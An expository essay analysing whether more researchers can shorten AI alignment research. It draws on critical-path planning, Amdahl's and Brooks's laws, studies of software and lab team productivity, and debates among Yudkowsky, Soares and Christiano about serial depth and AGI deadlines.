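# Can More Researchers Substitute for Time in AI Alignment Research?

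## What is the difference between researcher-years, calendar time and serial depth?

AI alignment is the work of making AI systems, including systems more capable than people, reliably pursue the goals their developers intend. How long that work takes matters most if there is a deadline, a date by which somebody will build such highly capable systems whether or not the alignment work is ready. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, a paper from the research organisation Forethought, describes a common view among people who expect superintelligent AI, that either developers align it or humanity permanently loses control of its future. The paper disputes that the outcome depends on alignment alone. But it expects that AI able to stand in for human researchers would compress decades of technological progress into a much shorter period. That would be a problem for any safety work that needs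 decades.

Whether hiring more people helps a project meet a deadline depends on how the parts of the work rely on each other. This is easy to miss because people use "years" for several different quantities. In the comments under *a note about differential technological development*, a post by the alignment researcher Nate Soares, one reader asked what "serial time" meant, and a comment in the same discussion explained serial years as calendar years, as opposed to researcher-years. That explanation leaves out the difference between the years a project has available and the minimum number it needs.

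A researcher-year is one person working on research for one year, and total effort is measured in researcher-years. Calendar time is the number of years that pass, however many people are working. Serial depth is the length in years of the longest chain of research steps in which each step needs the result of the one before.

Two projects can each require twelve researcher-years, and so have the same wage bill, but differ in how much adding people shortens them. Suppose the first consists of twelve independent year-long studies, each of a different AI model. Twelve people can finish it in a year. The second is a theory that grows in twelve year-long steps, each starting from the result of the one before. It takes twelve years whether one person or twelve people are assigned to it, because eleven of the twelve would always be waiting.

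### Research as a network of steps

Most projects lie somewhere between those extremes, and planners have a standard way of drawing them. Kelley and Walker (1959) described it in *Critical-Path Planning and Scheduling*, for engineering work at the chemical company DuPont. For each job, the planner asks what comes immediately before it, what comes immediately after it, and what can go on at the same time. The planner then draws each job as an arrow and joins the arrows wherever one job has to wait for another. Kelley and Walker called the longest route through the diagram the critical path, and a delay to any job on it delays the whole project. Other jobs have some slack, or "float", so a small enough delay to one of them doesn't change the finishing date, though it may delay jobs that come after it.

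Research steps can go into the same kind of diagram, with serial depth as the length of the critical path. Write W for the total work in researcher-years, D for the serial depth in years and N for the number of people. N people can do at most N researcher-years of work in a calendar year, so the project takes at least W/N years. Nobody can start a step before its inputs exist, so it also takes at least D years. Together:

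finishing time ≥ the larger of W/N and D

Suppose a project consists of three separate lines of enquiry, each with four year-long steps that must be done in order. The total work (W) is 12 researcher-years, and the longest chain of steps, or serial depth (D), is 4 years. The project takes one person 12 calendar years, two people 6 and three people 4. A hundred people would also need 4 years, because three are enough to work on every step that can start. With fewer than W/D people, here 3, the total work determines how long the project takes, and with more, the serial depth does.

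The formula gives a minimum time, but some networks of tasks take longer than that with the headcount it suggests. For example, the same 12 researcher-years and 4-year chain could consist of three steps in a row followed by nine independent steps that all need the third step's result. Only one person would then have anything to do for the first three years.

| People | Three separate lines of four steps | Three steps in a row, then nine side by side |
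|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 years | 12 years |
| 2 | 6 years | 8 years |
| 3 | 4 years | 6 years |
| 9 | 4 years | 4 years |
| 100 | 4 years | 4 years |

The project's length also has a ceiling. As long as nobody sits idle while a step is ready to start, the project takes at most D + (W − D)/N years, a result known in computer science as Brent's law. For two people on the 12-year project, the ceiling is 8 years, which is exactly how long the lopsided network takes. The ceiling is never more than twice the floor, whatever the shape of the network, so a planner who knows the total work and the serial depth can estimate the project's length to within a factor of two without the detailed diagram.

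It also follows that the value of extra people depends on which jobs they join. Kelley and Walker tested their method on a $10 million chemical plant, which a small team of engineers broke into 393 construction jobs. About 10% of the jobs were critical. By their calculations, the plant could open two months ahead of the official estimate at no extra cost, and a further two months would add only 1% to the variable direct cost, because so few jobs needed hurrying. They thought a project manager without the diagram would call a four-month saving impossible and, if pressed, would quote many times the price and rush every job. A computer produced these forecasts while the firm ran the site on its ordinary schedule, so they show what the method predicted more than what it achieved.

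Their paper also describes a schedule that called for 27 mechanics when only 8 were available. Fitting the work to 8 mechanics lengthened the critical path by about 20%. This is a single trade on a single job, and nobody should apply the ratio to research, but it illustrates that calendar time can change proportionally much less than headcount.

Adding people can also speed up a single step, up to a point. Kelley and Walker gave every job a "crash" duration, the shortest time in which anyone could do it, however much they spent. For example, a job may have room for only five men even if ten are willing to work on it. Serial depth, in the strict sense, is the sum of the crash durations of the steps on the longest chain. Before concluding that a project can't be done any faster, one should check whether its critical steps are already going as fast as they can.

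### Amdahl's law

Computer designers met the same problem when they considered joining many processors together. Amdahl (1967) pointed out that data management took up about 40% of the instructions in ordinary production runs, a share that had barely changed in ten years. A dedicated machine might halve it. Because data management appeared sequential, even a machine with unlimited processors for everything else would run only five to seven times as fast as a sequential one. He concluded that effort spent on parallel speed is wasted unless sequential speed improves by nearly as much.

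His paper contains no equations. The formula that now carries his name, which Gustafson (1988), in *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law*, writes out in order to argue with it, is

speed-up = 1 / (s + (1 − s)/N)

Here s is the share of the work that nobody can split, and N is the number of processors, or in our case people. One person takes 1 unit of time to do all the work. With N people, the serial share still takes s, and the time for the rest falls from 1 − s to (1 − s)/N.

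Let s be 10%, the share that Soares gives to slow serial work in an imagined alignment effort of 1,000 researcher-years. Ten people then work about 5.3 times as fast as one, a hundred work 9.2 times as fast, and no number of people can work more than 10 times as fast. If the job takes 100 researcher-years, ten people finish in 19 years and a hundred in 10.9. Going from a hundred people to a thousand saves less than ten months.

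Amdahl's law is closely related to the network floor. If s is the serial depth divided by the total work, the law gives exactly the ceiling above, D + (W − D)/N, because it describes a project in which everyone else stops while the serial part runs. In the 12-year example, three people would take 6.7 years under Amdahl's law, but only 4 if the work divided neatly into three lines of enquiry. Real research groups seldom stop working while one member thinks, so for a given chain Amdahl's law is somewhat pessimistic about small teams. For very large teams the difference disappears, since both formulas approach D.

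In another respect, Amdahl's law is too optimistic, because it assumes the divisible part of the work can be split without loss. Amdahl estimated that two processors sharing a memory would do only about 1.8 times the work of one. Researchers also have to communicate, and some will unknowingly duplicate each other's work. Economists capture this with a duplication parameter (λ), the exponent that relates a field's rate of progress to its size.

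Gustafson objected that Amdahl's formula assumes a fixed problem size. His group at Sandia National Laboratories ran three physics and engineering programs on a machine with 1,024 processors. The serial share was between 0.4% and 0.8%, for which Amdahl's formula allows a speed-up of roughly 110 to 200. Sandia reported speed-ups of 1,016 to 1,021, measured on problems that grew with the number of processors. Gustafson argued that people given a bigger machine use a finer grid or more time steps, and so solve a bigger problem in the same time. The parallel part of the work grows, while the serial part stays about the same size. If a share s′ of the time on a machine with N processors is serial, the machine does N + (1 − N) × s′ times as much work as a single processor could do in that time. With s′ at 10% and a hundred processors, that is about 90 times as much work, whereas Amdahl's formula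 gives a speed-up of 9.2 when 10% of a fixed job is serial.

This might justify hiring more people for some kinds of alignment work. A team that tests AI models for dangerous behaviour can use a hundred more people to test more models in more situations, and the extra breadth is useful. But meeting a deadline requires a particular result by a particular date. If that result lies at the end of a long chain of steps that must be done in order, a hundred times as many findings along the way do not bring it any closer, and the problem behaves like the fixed-size one Amdahl had in mind. Much of the disagreement about alignment is over which of these descriptions fits, and we can't determine that from the formulas.

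### Unknown networks and failed steps

So far we have assumed that the network of tasks is known in advance. Kelley and Walker's engineers could list their 393 jobs because people had built chemical plants before, and the team members averaged eight to ten years with the company. Even so, a decision about subcontracting and some design changes altered about 40% of the plan within a few months. Researchers on an unsolved problem know much less in advance. They usually learn which steps were necessary only after taking them, and even then they know only the route they followed, which may not have been the shortest.

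How bad this is depends partly on the state of the field. A paradigm is a shared set of concepts, methods and model solutions that researchers in a field use to decide what to work on. A field is pre-paradigmatic if its members do not yet agree on one. Researchers who share a paradigm can at least sketch the next few steps and argue about their order, while researchers without one may disagree about what the steps are.

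One commenter on Soares's post objected that putting serial work first presupposes somebody who can already allocate researchers to the right problems. If people learn how to allocate effort only from the results of parallelisable work, the commenter argued, the distinction between serial and parallelisable work breaks down.

Broad, divisible work such as surveying how current models behave may reveal which steps must happen in sequence. If so, it is on the critical path, even though it looks like work that can wait. Another commenter replied that alignment is still at the stage where "we have no idea what would be involved in doing it even in principle", and that large numbers of engineers become useful once somebody has found a framework. Both could be right. Any number for alignment's serial depth is a forecast, because some of the steps are still unknown.

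The other problem is that steps fail. Kelley and Walker saw that a version of their method with uncertain durations would suit applied research, but they set it aside because of difficulties they called partly philosophical and partly mathematical. They could not find a satisfactory measure of how critical a job is when job durations are uncertain.

A chain of research steps takes longer on average if steps can fail. Suppose each step in a four-step chain takes a year and has an even chance of failing, in which case someone has to try it again. The chain then takes eight years on average, with a one in sixteen chance of finishing in four. Extra researchers who attempt the same step independently can reduce the average, but the chain still takes at least four years.

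When a result depends on several lines of work, uncertainty about how long each will take also makes the expected completion date later. Suppose a result needs three independent lines of enquiry, each equally likely to take three years or five. Each takes four years on average, but the result has to wait for the slowest. The chance that all three finish in three years is only one in eight, so the average wait is 4.75 years. A planner who adds up average durations along the longest path will therefore tend to set too early a date.

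Later planners allowed for failure in their diagrams. Eisner (1962), in *A Generalized Network Approach to the Planning and Scheduling of a Research Project*, added branching points with an estimated probability for each branch, so that planners could rank the possible outcomes of a research programme. Enlow and Pritsker (1969), in *Planning R&D Projects Using GERT*, a study for NASA, used the network technique GERT to describe research and development through five milestones: problem definition, research, evaluation, a prototype and putting the solution to use. *Multiteam, Multiproject Research and Development Planning with GERT*, a later simulation study of several teams working on several projects, chose GERT because it allows loops, since researchers often have to return to a stage they thought they had finished.

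Each pass through such a loop lengthens the chain, so serial depth becomes a range of possible lengths, some much longer than planned. These methods also need a probability for every branch. An engineering firm can base these probabilities on past projects, but researchers working on an unsolved problem have to guess them.

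## Why do Yudkowsky and Soares think alignment is short of serial time?

Yudkowsky (2013), in *Do Earths with slower economic growth have a better chance at FAI?*, suggested that faster economic growth might be bad because it would speed up dangerous AI more than safe AI. Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a small organisation that studies AI alignment. "FAI" stands for Friendly AI, his name for a self-improving AI whose goals are good for people, and "UFAI" means an unfriendly one. He had grown up believing that growth was perhaps the largest part of human welfare, and he still thought this was roughly right for a world of steady technological progress. But he expected the future to depend on whether somebody builds FAI or UFAI first.

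Yudkowsky thought that if Friendly AI came too late, the most likely reason would be the serial depth of the research. The main missing piece was a theory of stable self-improvement, which would explain how an AI can repeatedly rewrite itself without losing its original goals. Another problem was getting the right goals into the AI in the first place. Both looked to him like mathematics, in which one insight builds on another. People who don't care about an AI's goals have an easier time building one, because many different designs might work. They can combine parts that separate teams have developed, and use computing power to make up for what they don't understand.

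If Yudkowsky is right, economic growth speeds up unfriendly AI more than Friendly AI. Suppose unfriendly AI takes 1,000 researcher-years of perfectly divisible work, and Friendly AI depends on a 25-year chain of insights. If 30 people are building unfriendly AI, Friendly AI is finished about eight years earlier. If growth doubles both fields, unfriendly AI takes less than 17 years, while Friendly AI still takes 25. Yudkowsky said he would prefer a world in which unfriendly AI arrives by default in 2055 to one in which it arrives in 2035. He asked whether a well-meaning person should pass up chances to help the economy grow, but he didn't propose sabotaging it, which he thought would be risky and ineffectual.

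When a commenter asked how to make work on Friendly AI easier to divide, Yudkowsky replied that he would consider trusting a sufficiently competent government with a Manhattan Project of thousands of researchers under enforced secrecy. He said this might not remove the need for serial depth, but it would let more people work in parallel without leaking results that help to build unfriendly AI. He regarded the scenario as politically impossible. Still, his argument isn't quite one against adding people, because part of his worry about a large field was leaks, which better secrecy could in principle address.

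Another commenter, Wei Dai, reached a similar conclusion about growth without using serial depth. In his example, unfriendly AI takes 1,000 units of work and receives 10 a year, while Friendly AI takes 2,000 and receives 1. With no growth, unfriendly AI arrives in 100 years. If both efforts grow by 5% a year, it arrives in about 35. Friendly AI has received only 100 of its 2,000 units by then in either case, so growth doesn't change how far the research gets, but it removes years in which something might have changed the ratio of effort. Yudkowsky's premise is more pessimistic, because it implies that even a large late change in the ratio might not be enough.

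### How likely is the argument to be right?

Paul Christiano, who later worked on alignment at OpenAI, objected in the comments that the argument strings together too many claims. He counted five:

- The most important thing about the future is whether people build friendly or unfriendly AI.
- This will happen quite soon, and relevant work is already under way.
- The outcome depends mainly on having a theory of goal stability.
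- Compared with unfriendly AI, the main difficulty in getting that theory is its serial depth.
- A 1% boost to the economy this year noticeably changes how parallel the relevant work is.

Christiano couldn't see how anyone could give any of these five more than an even chance, and he put the combination below 1%. Five even chances multiply to about 3%, so he must have thought some were less likely than that. After allowing for this low probability, he estimated that a 1% rise in productivity would make the future about 0.00002% worse, and he expected other effects of growth, such as a lower risk of war, to far outweigh this.

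Yudkowsky answered that one can make almost any event look improbable, even one that has already happened, such as the moon landing, by describing a single route to it in many steps. He gave the first claim odds of 5:1 or 10:1 in favour and the last 10:1 or better. The second seemed irrelevant to him, since even 80 years would not have convinced him that there was enough time. He merged the remaining two into the claim that Friendly AI involves problems that need a lot of insight and don't divide well, compared with the wide range of cobbled-together designs that might produce unfriendly AI. He gave this odds of between 2:1 and 4:1, a probability of 67% to 80%, and called it the main weak point of his case.

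Multiplying his figures gives a probability between one half and two thirds, at least fifty times Christiano's. Christiano didn't accept the diagnosis, replying that most events that did happen were also unlikely beforehand, and that a specific story about the future can be false in many ways.

The merged claim matters most for anyone deciding whether to hire alignment researchers, and Christiano attacked it separately. Even if safety depends on solving particular theoretical problems, he said, it doesn't follow that more people in the field make things worse. He compared this to arguing that adding people to a dam project makes them less likely to understand the dam before it goes up, because one of them might stumble on an ad hoc way to build it. This is a fair objection to treating all extra people as harmful. It is weaker against Yudkowsky's main scenario, in which most of the people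 building AI aren't working on the theory and won't wait for those who are.

### Soares's thousand researcher-years

Nate Soares, who was running MIRI at the time, turned the argument into numbers in his 2022 note on differential technological development. He was writing against researchers who justify work that makes AI more capable by saying that it advances alignment even more. He asked readers to suppose that aligning an AGI (artificial general intelligence, an AI with roughly the full range of human intellectual abilities) takes 1,000 researcher-years, as follows:

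- 900 researcher-years come in five-year pieces that people can work on at the same time. In principle, 180 people could finish them in five years. Soares thought 1,800 people over ten years more realistic, with a tenth of them doing the job correctly half the time.
- The other 100 come in four pieces of 25 years each, and nobody can finish any of the four in less than 25 years.

If AGI is 26 years away, there is just enough time to finish the project. Now suppose someone's research completes all 900 researcher-years of divisible work at once, but also brings AGI two years closer. The four long pieces still need 25 years and only 24 remain, so the project fails.

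Forty researchers are enough to finish in the minimum of 25 years. Four of them take one long piece each. The divisible work consists of 180 five-year pieces, and the other 36 researchers do five each. Adding more researchers doesn't save any time.

The example works only if the four long pieces can be done in parallel. If each piece needs the result of the one before, they take 100 years. Amdahl's law gives the same 100-year minimum because it treats the whole serial tenth as one chain. Soares must have meant the pieces to be done in parallel, because otherwise a 26-year deadline would be impossible to meet.

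| Researchers | Four long pieces side by side | Four long pieces in sequence |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 years | 100 years |
| 20 | 50 years | 100 years |
| 40 | 25 years | 100 years |
| 1,800 | 25 years | 100 years |

Soares concluded that the bottleneck is serial labour, not divisible labour, but in his example this depends on the size of the field. With 20 fully productive researchers, the divisible work finishes last, and doubling the field to 40 saves 25 years. On his more realistic assumption that only a twentieth of the effort counts, finishing the divisible work in 25 years takes 720 people rather than 36. So by his own numbers, a field of several hundred could still be short of people. However, he applied this discount only to the divisible work. If the four people on the serial work also did the job correctly only half the time, the project would take at least 50 years.

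The argument also depends heavily on the choice of 26 years. Losing two years is fatal only if AGI would otherwise have arrived between 25 and 27 years from now. If it was coming sooner, the long pieces would have been late anyway, and if it was coming later, they would still be finished in time. Nobody knows the date, so losing two years lowers the chance of success by the probability that AGI would have arrived in that window. If every year of the next 50 were equally likely, that would be four percentage points. The loss could still outweigh what the research achieves, but the two have to be compared. A commenter on Soares's post asked him to be more quantitative, largely because other effects of a researcher's work might matter more than its effect on when AGI arrives.

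### More people after the danger is obvious

Soares also imagined an argument with a conscientious AI capabilities researcher. The researcher admits that few calendar years may remain once AI is close to human level, but expects many more researcher-years, because by then the best minds will want to work on alignment, there will be money in it, and there will be an actual misaligned mind to study.

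Soares doubted that the world would respond so sensibly, but his main objection was that the plan would fail even if it did, because it assumes that alignment needs little serial labour. He found it hard to imagine anyone developing general relativity, or rebuilding algebraic geometry as Alexander Grothendieck did, without some researcher withdrawing for several years to rework the concepts. Even with luck, he expected only a handful of years between the first rudimentary AGI and the deadline.

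His rule of thumb was that alignment work divides better the closer it is to observing how present AI systems behave, because many people can make observations at once. Work is more serial the more it depends on having a good theory or the right concepts for thinking about minds. His clearest example of divisible work was a large number of people studying an artificial mind to find out what it is thinking. This requires comprehensible systems and tools for looking inside them, and he doubted that the field would get that far. He thought much of the alignment work of 2022 fell somewhere between the two kinds.

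Soares based his view that conceptual work is slow partly on a pattern he saw in the history of analysis, metamathematics and quantum physics. He believed that technical fields often grow up around slightly wrong concepts. People who learn the field from those concepts know enough to see the remaining confusions, and the younger ones are still flexible enough to find a different approach. In the worst case, then, a field has to wait for a new generation of researchers. If alignment needs three such rounds, he thought, five years won't be enough however large and important the field becomes, and even the 25 years in his example looked fast to him.

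This claim can be checked against the history of those fields. Soares offered it as his own reading, and examples that come to mind because they fit are weak evidence. Even if the pattern is real, it doesn't show that fields have to work this way. Perhaps few people were working on the problem, or younger researchers could have started sooner.

Soares still wanted a larger network of researchers on agent foundations, the theoretical study of what it is for a system to have goals and make decisions, because progress there seemed to him more serial than most of what the field produces. He objected to giving up calendar time in exchange for work that can be divided among many researchers.

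### Does alignment need a chain of insights?

One commenter on Soares's post pointed out that all his examples come from mathematics or theory, which the commenter thought were more serial than almost any other human activity. Engineering work is usually much easier to divide among people, and the commenter cited rapid technological progress in wartime as evidence.

The reply was that the examples were chosen deliberately, because alignment still lacked the framework that would turn it into an engineering problem. Another participant in the discussion thought this underestimated the field, which already had proposals such as iterated amplification, a scheme for training an AI by having people answer hard questions with the help of weaker AI assistants.

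The reply seems right that people can't divide up the work of carrying out a plan that doesn't exist yet. But it leaves open how good the plan has to be. Another commenter suggested that a non-rigorous "craft" of alignment might be good enough for AI up to about human level, and that developers could then use those systems to help extend the craft to the next, more capable ones. This works only if the craft stays ahead of the AI, which the commenter thought would probably require an agreement not to build systems that nobody knows how to align.

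Christiano had moved some way in this direction by August 2019. In Wiblin and Harris (2019), *Paul Christiano on whether we should leave a helpful message*, an episode of the 80,000 Hours podcast, he said he used to believe that an AI system had to understand exactly what people want over the very long term. He now thought a system might only need to respect people's short-term preferences well enough that they stay informed and in control, and can correct its course later. This leaves less to work out in advance, so the chain of insights may be shorter. He also gave a better than one in three chance of a good outcome even if theory and trial and error both fail, provided that people are cautious about deploying AI, or develop it more slowly, until they understand it better. That restraint would provide the missing calendar time.

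A commenter on Yudkowsky's post, owencb, disputed the idea that the work of insight can't be divided among people. owencb argued that institutions such as peer review already let many people contribute to work that looks naturally serial, and have allowed mathematicians to explore new areas fairly quickly. On this view, extra effort on Friendly AI would be only slightly less effective than one would first think. Another commenter, Vaniver, suspected that people are biased toward seeing their own work as more serial than it is and other people's as more divisible. To test this, he suggested asking people whether they would rather have two copies of themselves working for six months or one working for a year, and whether they would give the same answer for someone in a different field.

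Part of this dispute is empirical. We can check now whether adding people to alignment research has produced proportionally more of the results that later work builds on. We can also test whether a craft that works on present systems will work on much more capable ones, but developers will get decisive evidence only when they build those systems, which may be too late to start on a theory.

### Does building AI divide any better?

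Yudkowsky's argument compares alignment research with AGI research. If progress towards AGI also depends on a long series of steps that must be done in order, adding people and money doesn't bring the deadline much closer. A commenter called jimrandomh was more convinced that serial time limits Moore's law, the steady fall in the cost of computer components, than that it limits Friendly AI research. Chip research already had all the money it could use, and Friendly AI research didn't. Yudkowsky replied that his argument holds even if Moore's law runs at a fixed rate, because he thought the remaining work on unfriendly AI depended mostly on the total amount of research done.

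The record up to 2019 gave some support to Yudkowsky's picture of developers who spend money to get past what they don't understand. In the podcast, Wiblin and Harris cited an OpenAI analysis which found that the computing power behind the largest AI training runs had grown 300,000-fold in six years. Much of this growth came from developers spending more and using more processors at once. Christiano thought that scaling up existing methods far enough would almost certainly produce human-level AI, though he didn't know whether that would take ten or twenty years or require more scaling than is physically possible.

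Christiano drew some comfort from it too. If computing power matters most, only a few organisations can afford to compete, and they can reach an agreement more easily. He also expected steadier progress, with more time between when alignment problems become obvious and when leaving them unsolved is catastrophic.

A commenter on Soares's post asked whether he had a similar model for building AGI. If building AGI also has a serial part, researchers who speed up only the parallel part aren't bringing AGI much closer, and Soares has less reason to object to their work. The commenter guessed that Soares thinks this serial part is short or doesn't exist. The post covers only alignment, so Soares needs Yudkowsky's claim about unfriendly AI, or something like it, to show that faster capabilities work leaves less time for alignment.

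### Does faster growth use up serial time?

Katja Grace, who also researches the future of AI, replied to Yudkowsky that economic growth should make research less parallel. If the economy grows and the population doesn't, each person gets more done in a lifetime, so one person can do in sequence what would have taken several, without handing the work over to a newcomer who starts off ignorant. Better coffee lids and self-driving cars also give everyone, including researchers, more time to think. She said that for the researcher, this is like slowing down time.

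Even a small effect could matter in a case as finely balanced as Soares's. If growth brings AGI forward from 26 years to 24, the long pieces of work have to take 24 years instead of 25, so each researcher has to get about 4% more done per year, equivalent to an extra hour and forty minutes in a 40-hour week. But the extra time has to go into the steps that must be done in sequence, and growth has to provide it soon enough. Grace acknowledged that her conclusion could fail if growth speeds up many activities without speeding up people's ability to think and prepare, though she didn't find this obviously true. The answer depends on how researchers spend their time and whether the extra hours help them when they are stuck, which are empirical questions.

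In the Wiblin and Harris interview, Christiano said that faster AI progress across the board doesn't matter much from an alignment perspective. He said it mostly brings everything forward, and its other effects are small and hard to reason about. This is true if alignment research speeds up along with everything else, but Yudkowsky and Soares deny that it would. His answer assumes that the serial part of alignment is small, or that growth shortens it too, so it doesn't refute their argument.

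Christiano thought it sounded like a good trade to have twice as many people working on machine learning and AI, half of whom cared about making the long-term future go well, though he conceded that the main cost would be less time to think about the alignment problem. He valued the change in the field's character because he expected a field like that to handle problems better when they came up. For Soares, the same trade would be a disaster if it used up the last year of slack and the new people could only do work that can be split up.

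Christiano also gave a reason why moving faster early on might leave more time later. Progress may come in a sudden burst if developers invest little now and invest heavily only once AI can clearly replace a lot of human labour, but it should be steadier if they are already using most of the available computing power by then. This matters if some alignment research can't start until capable systems exist. A commenter on Soares's post gave an example from interpretability, the study of what goes on inside AI models. Researchers could mostly make sense of what the components of large image-recognition networks detect, but not those of small networks trained only on handwritten digits, so they needed the larger networks to do the work. In such cases, delaying the capable model also delays the research that depends on it.

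## What does it cost to add people to a project already under way?

In Soares's example, hiring more than forty researchers saves no time but does no harm. Managers of large projects often describe a worse result, in which newcomers slow down the people already there. Fred Brooks ran the development of OS/360, an IBM operating system, in the 1960s. When the project fell behind schedule, he added programmers, and he later concluded that this had delayed it further. In *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975), his book of essays on software engineering, he generalized the experience into what is now called Brooks's law: "Adding manpower to a late software project makes it later."

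Brooks gave three reasons why adding people can slow a project down. Somebody has to divide up the work again, and some of what people have already done is lost. The people who know the project best have to train the newcomers. And everyone has more colleagues to coordinate with.

He illustrated this with a task that should take three people four months. The first month's work takes two months, leaving nine person-months of work and two months on the schedule. The manager therefore adds two people. If one of the original three spends the third month training them, only two people do any of the planned work that month, and seven person-months remain. Five people would need 1.4 months to finish, even if they lost no time by re-dividing the work, so the project still finishes late.

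With these numbers, the five people still finish about two and a half weeks earlier than the original three, who would have finished at the end of the fifth month. Adding people would delay the project only if re-dividing the work and the extra communication took more than three person-months. Brooks thought these losses would roughly cancel the gain. Whether the law holds in a given case therefore depends on how large the losses are. Brooks himself called the law an "outrageous oversimplification", but he still stood by it two decades later. *Brooks' Law Repealed?* (1999) quotes him calling it "the best zeroth order approximation to the truth". It also cites a study of British software projects that had overrun their schedule or budget by more than 30%, in which about half of the managers had tried to rescue the project by adding staff.

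### How large can a team usefully get?

A project has to train newcomers and re-divide the work once for each batch. Communication takes time throughout the project, and that time grows faster than the team does. If everyone on a team of n people has to coordinate with everyone else, there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so five people make 10 pairs and fifty people make 1,225.

Suppose that each colleague takes up 2% of a person's working time, which is 48 minutes of a 40-hour week. Everyone then has a share 1 − 0.02 × (n − 1) of their time left for the work itself, and the team's output, in full-time equivalents, is

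output = n × [1 − 0.02 × (n − 1)]

| People | Pairs | Time each person spends coordinating | Output (full-time equivalents) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | 8% | 4.6 |
| 10 | 45 | 18% | 8.2 |
| 25 | 300 | 48% | 13.0 |
| 26 | 325 | 50% | 13.0 |
| 40 | 780 | 78% | 8.8 |
| 50 | 1,225 | 98% | 1.0 |
| 51 | 1,275 | 100% | 0 |

Output peaks at the equivalent of 13 full-time people, with a team of 25 or 26, and at 51 people nobody has any time left to work. A project that needs 26 person-years of work would take ten people a little over three years, 25 people two years and 50 people 26 years. Hiring becomes poor value well before the peak, since the thirteenth person adds only about half of one person's full-time work and the twenty-fifth adds 4%.

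The 2% is only an illustration, and the answer is sensitive to it. If each colleague takes 1% of everyone's time, the best size is about 50 people and the peak output is about 25 people's worth of work. The assumption that everyone has to talk to everyone is also doubtful, since few real teams of fifty work like that.

### When does adding people work?

Brooks exempted work that people can divide perfectly and do without talking to each other, such as picking cotton, where a hundred pickers are ten times as fast as ten. He also meant the law for projects that are already late. People hired early have time to make up for the work lost to training them, and in the 1995 edition of his book Brooks accepted that adding people early is much safer than adding them late.

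Better design can also reduce the need to communicate. If programmers split a system into modules and agree on how the modules connect, someone working on one module needs to know very little about the insides of the others. Brooks had wanted every programmer on OS/360 to see all the material, but in 1995 he conceded that the computer scientist David Parnas had been right to argue for hiding the insides of each module from people working on the others.

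In the model, dividing the fifty people into ten teams of five, with only the team leaders talking across teams, cuts the number of communicating pairs from 1,225 to 145. Ordinary members then spend 8% of their time coordinating and leaders 26%, so the same fifty people produce about 44 full-time equivalents of work instead of one. But somebody first has to find a way to divide the problem so that the teams rarely need each other, which is hard when nobody understands the problem well.

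### What do the studies of software teams show?

A manager can't run the same project twice with different staffing, so one approach is to simulate it. In *The dynamics of software project staffing*, Abdel-Hamid (1989) built a system-dynamics model of software development and used it to simulate the staffing of an actual project. In this kind of model, quantities like staff numbers and remaining work affect each other over time. In a companion paper, *A Study of Staff Turnover, Acquisition, and Assimilation* (1989), he studied how fast people leave, how fast managers replace them and how fast newcomers become productive. These rates could increase a project's cost and duration by as much as 40 to 60%.

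Abdel-Hamid and Stuart Madnick set out the model in a 1991 book and concluded that adding people to a late project always makes it more expensive but does not always make it later. This is weaker evidence than a measurement, because a simulation only works out the consequences of its builder's assumptions. The distinction between cost and delay still matters for alignment, where someone facing a deadline might be willing to pay more to finish sooner.

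Open-source software provides real data because public repositories record who changed what and when. In *How Much is the Whole Really More than the Sum*, Sornette, Maillart and Ghezzi (2014) studied 164 projects with between 5 and 1,678 contributors. They counted the active developers and the commits (batches of submitted changes) in each five-day window. On average, output grew as the number of active developers to the power 4/3, so twice as many developers produced about 2.5 times as much.

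They had two explanations. One developer's commit may prompt others, for example by containing a bug that someone else fixes. A larger group is also more likely to include one of the few developers who do most of the work. The effect appeared mostly in projects with no more than 30 to 40 developers. Causation may also run the other way, since a busy week before a release could bring in more developers and make each of them do more.

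Ingo Scholtes, Pavlin Mavrodiev and Frank Schweitzer reached the opposite conclusion in 2016 from 58 popular projects, each with more than 50 active developers. They counted everyone who had committed in the past 295 days as part of the team, and measured output by the number of characters developers changed. *Aristotle vs. Ringelmann* (Maillart and Sornette, 2016), a reply from two members of the first team, gives their result as output per team member falling in proportion to team size to the power −0.86. Doubling the team would then cut each member's output by 45%.

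Scholtes's team also objected to measuring work by commits, arguing that total commits must grow at least in proportion to the number of developers, since developers count as active only if they make at least one. Maillart and Sornette answered with an example in which five developers make 32 commits and 25 developers make 86. Their arithmetic is right, but it doesn't settle whether commits are a good measure of work.

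Their main explanation for the disagreement was that the samples differed, because 134 of the 164 projects in the first study had fewer than 50 contributors. Gut and Goldman tested this in *Revisiting Aristotle vs. Ringelmann* (2024) by running each team's method on the other's projects. The second team's method found diminishing returns in 130 of 159 projects from the first study, and the first team's method found increasing returns in 55 of the 58 projects from the second. So most of the disagreement came from the methods.

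Gut and Goldman traced part of it to two choices:

- Sornette and colleagues had apparently kept only those periods in which the relationship between team size and output was clearly different from zero, which discards periods when extra developers made little difference. Without the filter, 30 of 206 projects show diminishing returns instead of 4.
- Scholtes and colleagues had included each project's first days, when developers often upload work they did before the project went public. A team of one or two then looks astonishingly productive. Leaving out the first 330 days raises the number of projects with increasing returns from 29 of 217 to 76 of 207.

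After both corrections, about 85% of projects still show increasing returns by the first method, but only about 37% do by the second. Some of the remaining gap may come from how each side defines a team. A five-day window counts only people working that week, while a 295-day window includes many who aren't.

*Big Data = Big Insights?* (Gote, Mavrodiev and colleagues, 2022) is probably the best designed of these studies, although three of its four authors had also written the 2016 paper and so had a position to defend. It sampled 201 projects evenly across team sizes, from two members to more than 1,700, and compared eight measures of output. After controlling for the pattern of who edits whose code, doubling the team size was associated with 22% to 30% less output per member. Team size alone explained less than 15% of the variation. Developers who spent more of their effort editing other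 people's code also produced less, as one would expect if modular design saves time.

All of this depends on the tools that researchers use to extract data from repositories. *Oops!... I did it again* (Hoess, Paradis and colleagues, 2025) repeated three studies of software projects with four such tools. The broad conclusions of two studies held, but the choice of tool alone could change the conclusion of the third.

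### Do research groups behave the same way?

Laboratories are closer to alignment research than software projects are. Cook, Grange and Eyre-Walker (2015), in *Research groups*, asked the heads of British life-science groups how many people they had, and counted each group's papers over the previous five years. They got usable answers from 398 of the 2,849 researchers they emailed. The groups averaged 7.3 members, including the head, and the largest had 31. The number of papers grew as group size to the power 0.57.

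Cook and colleagues think output per person falls in larger groups because each group has only one head, who contributes as much as about five other members, and not because larger groups are harder to coordinate. A straight line fitted the data as well as a curve did. A group published about 10.1 papers in five years plus 1.9 for every member other than the head, with no sign that the twentieth member added less than the fifth. They concluded that funders would get more papers from more small groups, unless a postdoc or doctoral student costs less than a fifth as much as a group head. They added that recruiting more heads would probably lower the average quality of heads.

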